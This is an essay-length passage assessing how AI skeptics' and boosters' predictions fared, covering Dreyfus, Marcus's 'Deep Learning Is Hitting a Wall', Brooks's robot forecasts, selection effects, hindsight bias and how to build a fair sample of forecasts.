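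People usually cite chess as evidence against Dreyfus. In 1965 he wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. He insisted that he had only described the state of the field, and his wording supports this. The forecast that failed in 1967 came from an AI optimist, the pioneer Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within a decade, but it took four decades.

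But Dreyfus's explanation of the weakness was misleading. He thought that good players "zero in" on promising moves, while programs have to "count out" the possibilities, which quickly become too numerous. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by counting out about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus was right that the machine lacked a human ability, but he underestimated how well it could play without that ability. Litt described the same mistake in his own forecast about mathematics nearly thirty years later.

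Dreyfus's critique has failed as a claim about computers in general, because language models now cope with ambiguity and context, which he said computers could not handle. His narrower claim about the rule-based approach has survived. That approach had not produced these abilities in half a century, and the models learned them from examples instead of from rules people wrote. Unlike Marcus's 2020 complaint about GPT-2, Dreyfus's narrower claim was about a method that did not improve much when people put more work into it.

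### Predicting individual lives

One long-standing doubt about AI's performance in tests has held up, although skeptics have otherwise done badly in this area. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* that predicting the future is the one thing deep learning is "really bad at". They later replaced this with the more careful claim that accuracy is low when predicting what will happen to people, and that it is hard to beat linear or logistic regression. These are simple statistical methods that add up a few factors, each with a fixed weight.

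The main evidence is a competition that Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020. They gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 pieces of information about each one, from a child's birth to the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organizers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with four inputs did almost as well. Three of the inputs were facts about the mother, and the fourth was usually the same outcome measured six years earlier.

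The competition left open whether more data would help, since a few thousand families is very little for deep learning. Germans Savcisens and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a model called life2vec. They used records of the jobs, incomes, addresses and medical visits of about six million people in Denmark, and represented each life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. The model predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within the next four years. It was right about 78% of the time in a sample where half the people died in that period, and it beat the best other method by about 11% on the researchers' main measure.

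So we can no longer assume that machine learning barely beats regression when a country's full records are available. The improvement was modest, though, and age and illness already do much to predict early death. The same approach may not make grades or evictions predictable. Ian Lundberg and colleagues, who interviewed some of the American families for a 2024 paper, distinguish two sources of error. A model may have been trained on too few cases to learn the pattern, which more data can fix. Or the data may not include what decides the outcome, often because it has not happened yet. If a parent loses a job when the child is twelve, no method can find that in records that stop at age nine.

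That gives this doubt a firmer basis than most. LeCun was mistaken about what text contains, and a better model handled his example of the pushed table correctly. A better model would not help with an event that nobody has recorded. However, the argument doesn't show how much of a life is unpredictable in this way, and researchers have not yet rerun the American competition with data on the Danish scale.

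### How far the pattern goes

Doubts about when a technology would arrive, and about robots and institutions, have generally held up better than doubts about what a model could do in a test. This pattern appears in Brooks's predictions and in a single remark by Hinton. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that a product often needs five or ten years after a successful prototype, because unanticipated cases keep coming up in the real world. In another 2026 post, Brooks says that a new technology takes decades, "essentially a human lifetime", to reshape the world economy.

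Timing explains some of the difference. Researchers can refute a doubt about an exam question in an afternoon by testing a new model, but refuting a 2018 forecast about taxis in fifty cities would have taken years of building. Doubts that take longer to test go unrefuted for longer, whether or not they are sound. A forecast of "no earlier than 2028" also gives no reason to expect failure in 2035. Brooks's robot forecasts rest largely on one obstacle, the difficulty of handling people and objects safely, so they are not fully independent confirmations of his view. If somebody solves that problem, several of his later dates could turn out to be wrong.

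There are also clear exceptions. Caplan and Litt put dates on their doubts, but both gave AI years longer than it needed. Zitron's doubts were about business rather than tests, and they also did badly. Brooks predicted when robots would be deployed, but Waymo's service in San Francisco came years before he thought possible.

Brooks says he also did not foresee how quickly one technology outside AI would be deployed. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he made his forecasts and 582 times by January 2026, which he calls a very high rate of growth for any complex technology. Falcon 9 already worked reliably in 2018, as Waymo's taxis do now, but no robot that can help an old person out of bed has reached that stage.

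## Who decides whether a vague prediction failed?

Usually the forecaster and the forecaster's critics each judge the prediction themselves, and they disagree. The best-known case is Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. Critics count it among the worst misses in the history of AI forecasting, but Marcus thinks it has proved correct.

### What the essay predicted

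Marcus predicts less in the essay than its title suggests. He comes closest to the title's claim when he writes that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" and that returns are "perhaps" diminishing. He gives no deadline and names no test that future models would fail.

Marcus was attacking the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2020, which describe how language models get better at predicting text as they grow. He called these laws "mere observations that might not hold forever", and argued that predicting words well is different from understanding them. He also cited research on models larger than GPT-3 in which scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He thought AI would very likely have to combine neural networks with the symbol manipulation of early AI, an approach called neurosymbolic, or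 hybrid, AI.

Critics judge Marcus's essay by its title, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall," which they take to mean that progress would stop. Progress continued. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 a month later, ChatGPT in November and GPT-4 the following March. The critics can also cite the body of the essay, because GPT-4 improved on the abilities that Marcus had described as faltering. It correctly answered LeCun's question about what happens to an object on a table when the table is pushed, and it got an A on Caplan's midterm.

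Marcus prefers to judge his 2022 essay line by line. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he graded about twenty of its passages in 2024 and marked none of them wrong. Many were descriptions of AI at the time or general opinions, such as his remark that few fields have had so much hype. In another, he responded to a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that computers would read legal documents and give medical advice within a few years. His response was "Maybe, but maybe not", which no outcome could have made false, and he graded it "Pending/still true". He regretted only the title, which he would have softened slightly.

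### The case for vindication

Marcus went further in early 2025, writing in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that a key claim of the essay had been that adding data and computation to existing language models would not produce AGI. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay had been about this. By 2025 developers were getting much of their progress from reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Marcus took the need for a new technique as confirmation. He also counted DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 as partly neurosymbolic, because its training used fixed rules to check some answers. Hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and reasoning errors had persisted, as he had warned. He conceded that he had not foreseen how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might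 work.

His summary fairly describes one argument in the essay, but that argument is much narrower than the title. Scaling is only one way to improve a neural network. Reasoning training is another, and it is still deep learning because it adjusts the parameters of the same kind of network. Many boosters also expected progress from more than scaling, and Aschenbrenner's forecast depended partly on "unhobbling".

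The evidence for hybrid AI is mixed. DeepSeek used rules to check R1's answers during training, but the trained model is an ordinary neural network that runs without them. Current AI agents are a better example for Marcus because they write and run programs, which manipulate symbols in just the sense he described. But he had predicted that deep learning would be "only a tiny part" of trustworthy AI, and in these agents the neural network determines what to write and what to do with the result. The essay also named AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as existing hybrids. If any network that works with a conventional program counts as a hybrid, the prediction was almost sure to come true.

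### What pretraining did next

The claim that pure scaling had run out looked strongest in 2025. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index of AI capability. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that investors had put roughly half a trillion dollars into a premise he had long thought unlikely to succeed.

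OpenAI's figures from November 2026 complicate this. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), records how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, before any reasoning training. The measure is log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better.

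OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing the company's groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that the typical probability (the geometric mean) a model assigned to the right next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

The improvement was very uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that it has improved about seven times as fast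 since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

Marcus had reason to think in 2025 that pretraining had stalled at OpenAI, but the stall ended within about a year. Signs that it might end had already appeared in December 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that both Google and OpenAI had improved their pretraining, which surprised people who thought there was little room left for improvement.

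The size of the jump is in some doubt. OpenAI tested on a small set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve for Anthropic, the company Kaplan co-founded, which also falls over time. Kaplan, whose scaling laws Marcus had attacked, notes that the measure leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

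The figures also don't show how much of the improvement came from scale. OpenAI plotted its results by date, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against the amount of computation. If better methods produced most of the improvement, Marcus's narrow claim about scaling could still be true. His title would still be wrong, because better methods of training a neural network to predict text are progress in deep learning.

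Pachocki also disagrees with Marcus about which techniques deserve credit for AI progress. He thinks the other techniques in modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor, while Marcus treats reasoning training as evidence that prediction was not enough. They can both be right, because the later stages may be necessary and still depend on what pretraining supplies. No leading developer has relied on scale alone since 2022, so nobody has tested whether it would have reached AGI. Deep learning as a whole had not hit a wall by late 2026.

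### Reversing the forecast

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, graded another set of Marcus's predictions, seven forecasts for 2024 that Marcus had posted that March. At the end of the year, Marcus judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3. Habryka wrote the opposite of each forecast and asked which version described 2024 better, a method that makes the grader work out what would have counted as a miss.

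Marcus forecast that there would be seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4. Habryka counted more than twenty, from more than ten companies, using the computation spent on training as a rough guide to ability, so the forecast failed as worded. Marcus objected that very few such models existed when he wrote, and that people were surprised to hear they would become common. He was right about the direction, and Habryka gave him about a third of a point for it.

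Another of Marcus's forecasts for 2024 was "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". Habryka thought the year had plainly brought a massive advance, because OpenAI released o1 and announced o3. Marcus answered that his explicit yardstick was GPT-5, which had not appeared. Predicting its absence was a real success, since in January 2024 a prediction market had put the chance of GPT-5 by the end of the year at 76%.

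The grade depends on whether the words in parentheses define "massive advance" or only give an example of one. Marcus was right if they define it, but if they are only an example, reasoning models count against him, and Epoch AI's index suggests they were a large advance. The wording can be read either way, and the reversal test can't be used to choose between the readings.

Habryka gave Marcus's predictions a total of 3.25 out of 7, though he thought 4 was also defensible. Marcus called the review uncharitable and biased. The scoring method is biased against precise forecasts, because a prediction of seven to ten models can be too high or too low, while a prediction of "several" is hard to get wrong. The method also gives no extra credit for being right when most people expected the opposite, as Marcus was about GPT-5's release.

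### Scoring 2,218 claims

In March 2026, the programmer davegoldblatt published a much larger attempt to grade Marcus's claims, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. It covers 474 of Marcus's Substack posts going back to May 2022. Language models extracted 2,218 claims they classified as testable. Anthropic's Claude scored each claim against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. As a cross-check, ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared these with AI companies' own documents.

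Marcus came out right more often than wrong on the claims that the models could check, and he did best when he was specific and technical. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage republished, davegoldblatt reported that the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations (about 68) and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble (about 26). The other claims in each group did not all get the opposite verdict, since a verdict could also be mixed or still pending. Claims that deep learning was hitting a wall did worst, and Marcus made them more often as the evidence against them grew.

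No person checked the verdicts, and Claude's pipeline stored them without reasons or sources, so readers who doubt a verdict have to research it from scratch. One commenter asked why Claude had accepted a claim that Tesla's product names mislead drivers and might cause deaths. davegoldblatt replied that good evidence existed but admitted the dataset did not include it, and described the work as closer to a first draft than a final verdict.

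A different model might well have graded the claims differently. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, five leading models rated about 1,000 claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking platform, and the models failed to agree on 63% of them. The models used a five-point scale from true to false, so some of those disagreements may have been slight.

Even with better grading, the score would depend on which claims are counted. Commenters found entries such as "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", which is true but predicts nothing. Others objected that Marcus says many things that nearly everyone accepts, such as that language models make mistakes, and then draws sweeping conclusions from them. Suppose a critic makes 99 safe observations and also predicts that the AI industry will collapse. If the industry thrives, the critic is still 99% accurate, but anyone who acted on the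 one claim that mattered has lost money. Repetition also distorts the total, because a writer who makes the same mistaken prediction in thirty posts has made one error but may be counted as having made thirty.

### When the words change

Even a prediction with a date can be hard to judge because of its wording. In early 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" to his scorecard, for events that look like something he said would take much longer but that differ from what people had been promising.

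Brooks's main example is the driverless taxi. He says that in 2018 everyone expected the cars to drive themselves. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, but remote staff direct them, customer agents take passengers' calls, and gig workers come out to shut doors that riders leave open. Brooks has a point that this falls short of the original promise.

However, he is inconsistent. He accepts remote help in his forecast about fifty cities, which is generous because it makes the event more likely to happen early and prove him wrong. But he still insists on a stricter standard in his forecast about free choice of pickup and drop-off points, which would clearly have failed under the looser one.

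The meaning of "flying car" has changed even more. Brooks predicted that Americans with enough money would not be able to buy one before 2036, and he meant a vehicle that could also drive on a road. People now use the term for electric helicopters without wheels. The head of one company told him it had sold six single-seaters to wealthy buyers for $4 million each. His forecast may already have failed by today's usage. But the fair test is the 2018 meaning, under which it still stands, because he could not have known that the term would change.

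### What makes a prediction gradable

Four things would have prevented most of these disputes: a threshold, a deadline, a named judge and a stated probability.

A threshold specifies how much has to happen for a prediction to count as correct. Marcus's list for 2025 included the forecast that "reasoning flubs" would continue to haunt AI, which a single mistake could confirm. A much better forecast on the same list was that by the end of the year, no system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Boosters leave out thresholds too. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". He gave a rough deadline but no test for "smarter".

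A skeptic's prediction can come true as well as fail if it has a deadline. Who judges it matters when the wording doesn't settle the outcome, as when Alexander and his readers disagreed about whether a basketball was red or orange. Marcus left one of his 2025 forecasts to "community consensus", which can't settle the outcome if the community is split.

A forecast's stated probability shows how much a miss should count. Marcus sorted his 2025 forecasts into high, medium and low confidence, which was better than "may" and "perhaps", but high confidence could mean 75% or 99%. When forecasters give numbers, readers can check whether about nine in ten of their 90% forecasts came true.

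For example, Marcus could have written in 2022 that there was an 80% chance no language model would score above 60% on Hendrycks's MATH problems by the end of 2024, with the test's creators as judges. That forecast would have failed, since the best score by then was above 90%. He might well have rejected those terms and chosen a different test, but his readers would still have known in 2022 which limit he was predicting.

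## How does selection shape the list people remember?

Selection mostly makes AI skeptics look worse than their full record would. A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when the outcomes of cases affect which ones people collect. Careful grading can't correct this distortion, because chance and other people's interests have already determined which predictions reach a grader. Part of it is nobody's fault, because it results from how skeptics word their claims.

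### Claims with no deadline

A claim that AI will never do something, such as LeCun's remark about the object on the table, can be refuted but never confirmed, because AI might still do it later. Suppose skeptics make 100 such claims about 100 different tasks, and AI does 40 of the tasks within ten years. Forty claims have then failed and 60 are still open, so anyone who counts only the settled claims will find that the skeptics were wrong every time. The failure rate would also be 100% if AI had done only five of the tasks, even though the skeptics would then have been much better judges of AI.

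The difference shows up once the claims have a deadline:

| Tasks AI does within ten years | Worded as "never" | Worded as "not within ten years" |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 40 failed, 60 open | 40 failed, 60 came true |
| 5 of 100 | 5 failed, 95 open | 5 failed, 95 came true |

The rewording is a little generous to the skeptics, because "never" is a stronger prediction than "not within ten years" and could still turn out to be wrong in year eleven. But a list of failures leaves out the 60 claims that survived.

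The number of failures carries some information when the total number of predictions is known. Forty failures in 100 predictions is a worse record than five in 100. But nobody knows how many predictions skeptics have made about AI, so ten failures might come from twelve predictions or from a thousand.

An argument can occasionally show that a skeptic is right to say something will never happen. Physics rules out perpetual motion machines, for example, so we already know that people who said nobody would ever build one were right. Few doubts about AI have that kind of support. The closest is Lundberg and colleagues' point that no method can find an event in a family's records before it has happened.

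Boosters benefit from the reverse asymmetry, because a prediction like "AI will match humans one day" can come true but can never be proven wrong. Park (2021), in *The Unvirtuous Prediction of the Pessimistic Induction*, criticizes philosophers who predict that new scientific theories will replace the present ones without saying when, since readers may get to praise them for being right but can never blame them for being wrong. Events can therefore settle undated predictions only in favor of boosters over skeptics.

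### Stories worth repeating

A failed prediction gets onto the list only if somebody repeats it. People enjoy stories in which an eminent person is spectacularly wrong, and they sometimes invent such stories.

One of the best-known stories is that Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. Shapiro, the editor of *The Yale Book of Quotations*, reports in *Our Daily Bleg* that the earliest record he had found of this sentence was in a 1981 book of mistaken predictions. A German magazine had credited Watson with a similar estimate in 1965, still two decades after the supposed date. IBM says that people misunderstood something Watson's son told shareholders in 1953. He said that the company had shown its plans for one machine to about 20 possible customers, hoping for five orders, and had received 18.

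The economist Robert Gordon used the Watson remark in a 2012 paper as one of four "classic examples" of pessimism about innovation that proved wildly wrong. But the journalist Kevin Maney had debunked all four in 2005, according to Conversable Economist's *Technological Pessimism and Too Good to Check Quotations* (2012). Nobody has found evidence that Watson made his remark, or that Bill Gates said 640 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anyone. A Western Union memo dismissing the telephone was real, but Alexander Graham Bell was trying to sell the company his patents at the time, and it soon started its own telephone business. The head of Warner Brothers asked who wanted to hear actors talk because he expected music to be the main attraction of sound films. Gordon repeated the quotations even though he had no reason to make pessimists look foolish, since he was himself arguing that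 American growth might be ending.

In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, who ran Britain's National Physical Laboratory, really did write that one computer might well be enough for the whole country. His remark is far less famous than the one attributed to Watson, who probably never made it.

Invented quotations are a smaller problem for recent predictions about AI, because anyone can look up the public predictions of LeCun, Marcus and Caplan. Selective quotation is a greater danger, as when critics judge Marcus's 2022 essay by its title.

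People who compile lists also have reasons to prefer failures. Gizmodo's *7 Famous Quotes About the Future That Are Actually Fake* comes from a blog that describes failed predictions as "kind of our bread and butter", though it warns that some are misleading or completely fabricated. Other compilers copy from one another, so a quotation that appears in five lists may have only one original source, or none. The handout *Bad Tech Predictions*, for example, gives four earlier collections as its sources.

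The handout also includes a failed optimistic prediction, Gates's 2004 claim that spam would be solved in two years. Lists like this are evidence that famous people make bad forecasts, but they can't show whether doubters make more of them than enthusiasts do.

### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in a series of experiments in 1975, described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating the outcome, but each group read a different one, so three were misinformed.

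In one version of the test, students who had not been told the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across different passages and outcomes. In every one, people who had been told the outcome rated it as more likely than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The relative increase was largest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand.

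In a second experiment, students were asked to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen. In a third, they overestimated what other people had foreseen. Similarly, someone who reads LeCun's prediction today knows that GPT-4 answered his question, which is likely to make the mistake look more obvious, and LeCun more foolish, than in 2022.

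People also tend to misremember their own predictions once they think they know what happened. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. After each trip, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. This share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was much weaker for events they believed had not happened, with 57% mostly remembering lower probabilities than they had given.

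If that difference carries over to AI, it favors the boosters. When a model passes an exam, people notice, and some will later believe they expected it all along. Fewer people will remember having doubted that household robots would arrive, because no event marks their absence.

The evidence for hindsight bias in this kind of experiment is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found a moderately large effect, but the database records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. The bias is therefore a reason to check what people wrote at the time, but the size of the effect is too unsettled to justify subtracting ten points from everyone's recollection.

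### Coffee and moonshine

Skeptics about the dangers of AI also argue from other people's failed predictions. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discusses what he calls the "coffeepocalypse" argument: people once feared that coffee would cause terrible problems, coffee turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine too. LeCun, among others, has compared fears of AI doom to fears of coffee.

Alexander objects that a false alarm about coffee is no evidence about AI. He compares the argument to claiming that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. But he notices that he had accepted an argument of the same form from someone on his own side, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about the risks of AI. Russell tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out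 how to produce one, and concludes that nobody should be too sure superintelligent AI is impossible.

Alexander looks for a better reading of both arguments. If each example is only meant to show that confident people can be mistaken, it refutes only someone who claims to be 100% certain, and hearing about a lottery winner is no reason to expect to win. Each example may instead be meant to remind the audience of many others like it, but there are also many examples on the other side. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded gasoline, and experts who called perpetual motion impossible were right.

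Someone who cites coffee as a warning against worry would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and someone who cites Rutherford would have to show that mistaken claims of impossibility outnumber correct ones. Both arguments lack a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among all cases of a kind, including the ones nobody remembers. Alexander thinks finding it is somewhere between never having been done and being impossible in principle. He also admits that demanding base rates would eliminate more than 90% of public argument.

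He also argues that examples are weaker evidence when people go looking for them. Suppose somebody argues that Russia will win a war because it has good tanks. If that person searched for Russian advantages, the tanks show only that Russia is ahead in at least one of perhaps a hundred respects, which was likely anyway. The tanks would be better evidence if the person had come across them by chance. Similarly, ten failed skeptics are weak evidence if someone searched for them, because the search pushes the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another) toward one.

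Aschenbrenner's list is still better evidence than the coffee example, because his cases concern the same technology as his forecast and some of the people he quotes are still making predictions about it. Coffee has almost nothing in common with AI. Rutherford's case falls somewhere in between, and it shows that an eminent scientist's doubt is not enough to settle a question.

Retelling has also made Rutherford's story more dramatic. *Nature* reported in September 1933 that he had called expectations of power from atomic transmutation "the merest moonshine". According to Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, he was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from an accelerator, which were a hopeless source of energy. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* says he understood better than anyone how much energy the atom held, and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live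 in peace. Szilard thought of a chain reaction using neutrons instead the day after Rutherford spoke, but nobody achieved a self-sustaining reaction until 1942. Rutherford's remark would have been correct as a prediction for the following five years.

### Mocked warnings that came true

Some of the predictions people remember as failures may have been correct. Alexander notes in passing that the fears about coffee were not so silly, because rulers worried that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and people did use them to organize for the revolutions in England and France. In *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), the blogger algon33 extends this to other warnings that people now laugh at. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did reduce people's ability to recite long poems from memory. algon33 also says that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex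 works.

The last claim is much harder to establish than the first, and the post offers no evidence for it. The post's examples are also just as handpicked as the ones it responds to. The author concedes that the warnings got many details wrong and exaggerated the damage, and thinks the innovations were worth having on balance. For example, the prediction that coffee shops would destroy society failed, though a prediction that they would help rebels organize would have come true.

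Still, the author chose cases that people who argue against worrying like to cite, and several of them look quite different when examined. Anyone using a list of AI skeptics' failed predictions likewise has to check each one before counting it.

### How skeptics chose their examples

Skeptics also select the evidence they present. Marcus and Davis chose the prompts for their 2020 critique of GPT-3 in a way that made failures more likely. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, they explain that they first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts that the game handled reasonably and kept no record of them. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3 itself, so a colleague ran the remaining prompts.

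Of the resulting 157 tests, Marcus and Davis counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They rightly describe these numbers as "essentially meaningless". The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that AI Dungeon might have answered a hundred prompts well for every failure on the published list. If AI Dungeon and GPT-3 had behaved identically, every published answer would have been a failure, however good the system was.

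To their credit, Marcus and Davis published the full set and described how they had chosen it. But their article for the general public, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), drew the sweeping conclusion in its subtitle that the program "has no idea what it's talking about". Examples picked this way can show that GPT-3 made a certain kind of mistake, but not how often it did.

In 2022, Alexander tried six of the examples on a newer GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6, but his test was selective too. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that he had tested only prompts the old version had got wrong, so he could find improvement but not decline. GPT-3's answers also varied from one attempt to the next. If each answer had a 50% chance of being right, an unchanged model would have got about three of the six right on a second try.

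Davis and Marcus ran 80 of the original examples through the newer version, including those the older one had got right. The success rate rose only from 45% to 50%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 when asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five.

They graded strictly, counting one answer as a failure even though their only objection was that it suggested asking for a fork to eat soup. They also agreed that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers. So Alexander was right that many of the publicized faults were gone, but his test exaggerated how much the model had improved on this set of questions. Neither test measures how well GPT-3 did on ordinary questions, because all the prompts came from the set that AI Dungeon had failed.

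In 2026, Marcus complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its system's failure rate in mathematics. His complaint is as valid as nostalgebraist's objection against Marcus was.

### The graveyard of scientific theories

The argument from failed skeptics has the same structure as the pessimistic induction, which philosophers of science have debated for decades. The pessimistic induction is an argument against scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least roughly true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* presents it, history is full of theories that worked well in their day but that scientists later abandoned as false, so they will probably abandon today's successful theories too.

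Its supporters usually rely on Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), which lists a dozen discarded theories and entities, including phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly released) and the ether (the medium that supposedly carried light). Critics reply that Laudan picked them because they had failed. Ludwig Fahrbach adds that scientists had abandoned everything on the list more than a century ago, in a period that produced only about 5% of all scientific work.

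A list like Laudan's can support two different arguments. If a realist claims that every successful theory is true, a few counterexamples refute the claim, no matter how they were found. But the list can show that most theories fail only if it is representative of theories in general. Aschenbrenner's examples likewise refute only the claim that experts are never wrong about the limits of deep learning.

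The philosopher Moti Mizrahi proposed drawing theories at random as a remedy. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi searched two science dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", then used a random number generator to pick 40 of the 1,046 resulting entries. Scientists still accept 32 of the 40, such as electrons and enzymes. They have abandoned three (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis), and the other five are in dispute. In an earlier sample of 40 theories that Mizrahi drew in much the same way, 15% had been abandoned, or 27% counting the disputed ones.

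Three out of 40 is 7.5%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, which is still far below what the claim that most theories are abandoned would require. But a random sample represents only the collection it is drawn from. *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), a blog post about the earlier sample, points out that dictionaries of current science are much less likely to include abandoned theories. Mizrahi answers that his dictionaries do cover some, including phlogiston. The post also notes that a recent theory has had less time to run into contrary evidence. Another philosopher, K. Brad Wray, called the earlier sampling preliminary, and Mizrahi's second attempt has the same weakness.

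Both criticisms apply to AI. Randomly sampling famous predictions would not help much, because predictions often become famous for how they turned out. Older predictions have also had more time to fail. A 2015 claim that AI would never do something has had eleven years to be proven wrong, compared with about one year for a claim made in 2025.

### What a fair sample would need

To get a fair sample of AI predictions, a researcher would have to choose sources without regard to how the predictions turned out. One could, for example, collect every forecast about AI in a fixed set of newspapers, podcasts and conference panels from 2016 to 2020. The researcher would have to define in advance what counts as a prediction, include boosters' claims as well as skeptics', and count repeats of a claim by the same person only once, and could then draw claims at random from the collection.

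The simplest way to handle undated claims is to check them all after the same interval, say five years, and report how many have failed, come true or remain open. A claim that AI will never do something would then appear in the results even if it hadn't been refuted. Reporting it as "not refuted after five years" avoids giving the skeptic credit for being right about "never".

Graders should use criteria written before the outcome, if any exist, and should not see who made the claim. Hiding the outcome is usually impossible, since most graders will know whether AI can now write an essay. Recording how many informed people disagreed with each claim when it appeared would also help, because otherwise safe claims would improve a forecaster's score as much as bold ones.

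The sample would have to be fairly large. If half of 100 randomly drawn claims had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 40% to 60%. With 40 claims, the range would be about 35% to 65%. Estimating separate rates for skeptics and boosters, or for exams and household robots, with the same precision would require as many claims in each group.

Even a sample like this would cover only what people chose to say in public. Someone who expects AI to progress at an ordinary pace has little reason to write an article about it, and an editor has little reason to print one. Forecasting panels partly avoid this problem by recording every member's answers to the same questions in advance, but they can't recover what people who kept quiet in 2016 expected at the time.

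## What do forecasts recorded in advance show?

Since 2024, AI has done better on tests than most forecasters had predicted, and AI researchers and skilled forecasters underestimated it too. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on the wider economy by now.

Forecasts recorded in advance avoid most of the problems with remembered predictions. The records include dull forecasts that came true as well as spectacular failures, and they don't depend on forecasters' memories. Most organizers also ask for a number or a date, which leaves less room for disputes like the one over Marcus's 2022 essay. The records are still somewhat selective, because somebody has to choose the questions.

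Crowds of forecasters are usually quite accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, although forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased. If forecasts about AI were consistently wrong, that would therefore need an explanation.

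### Surveys of AI researchers

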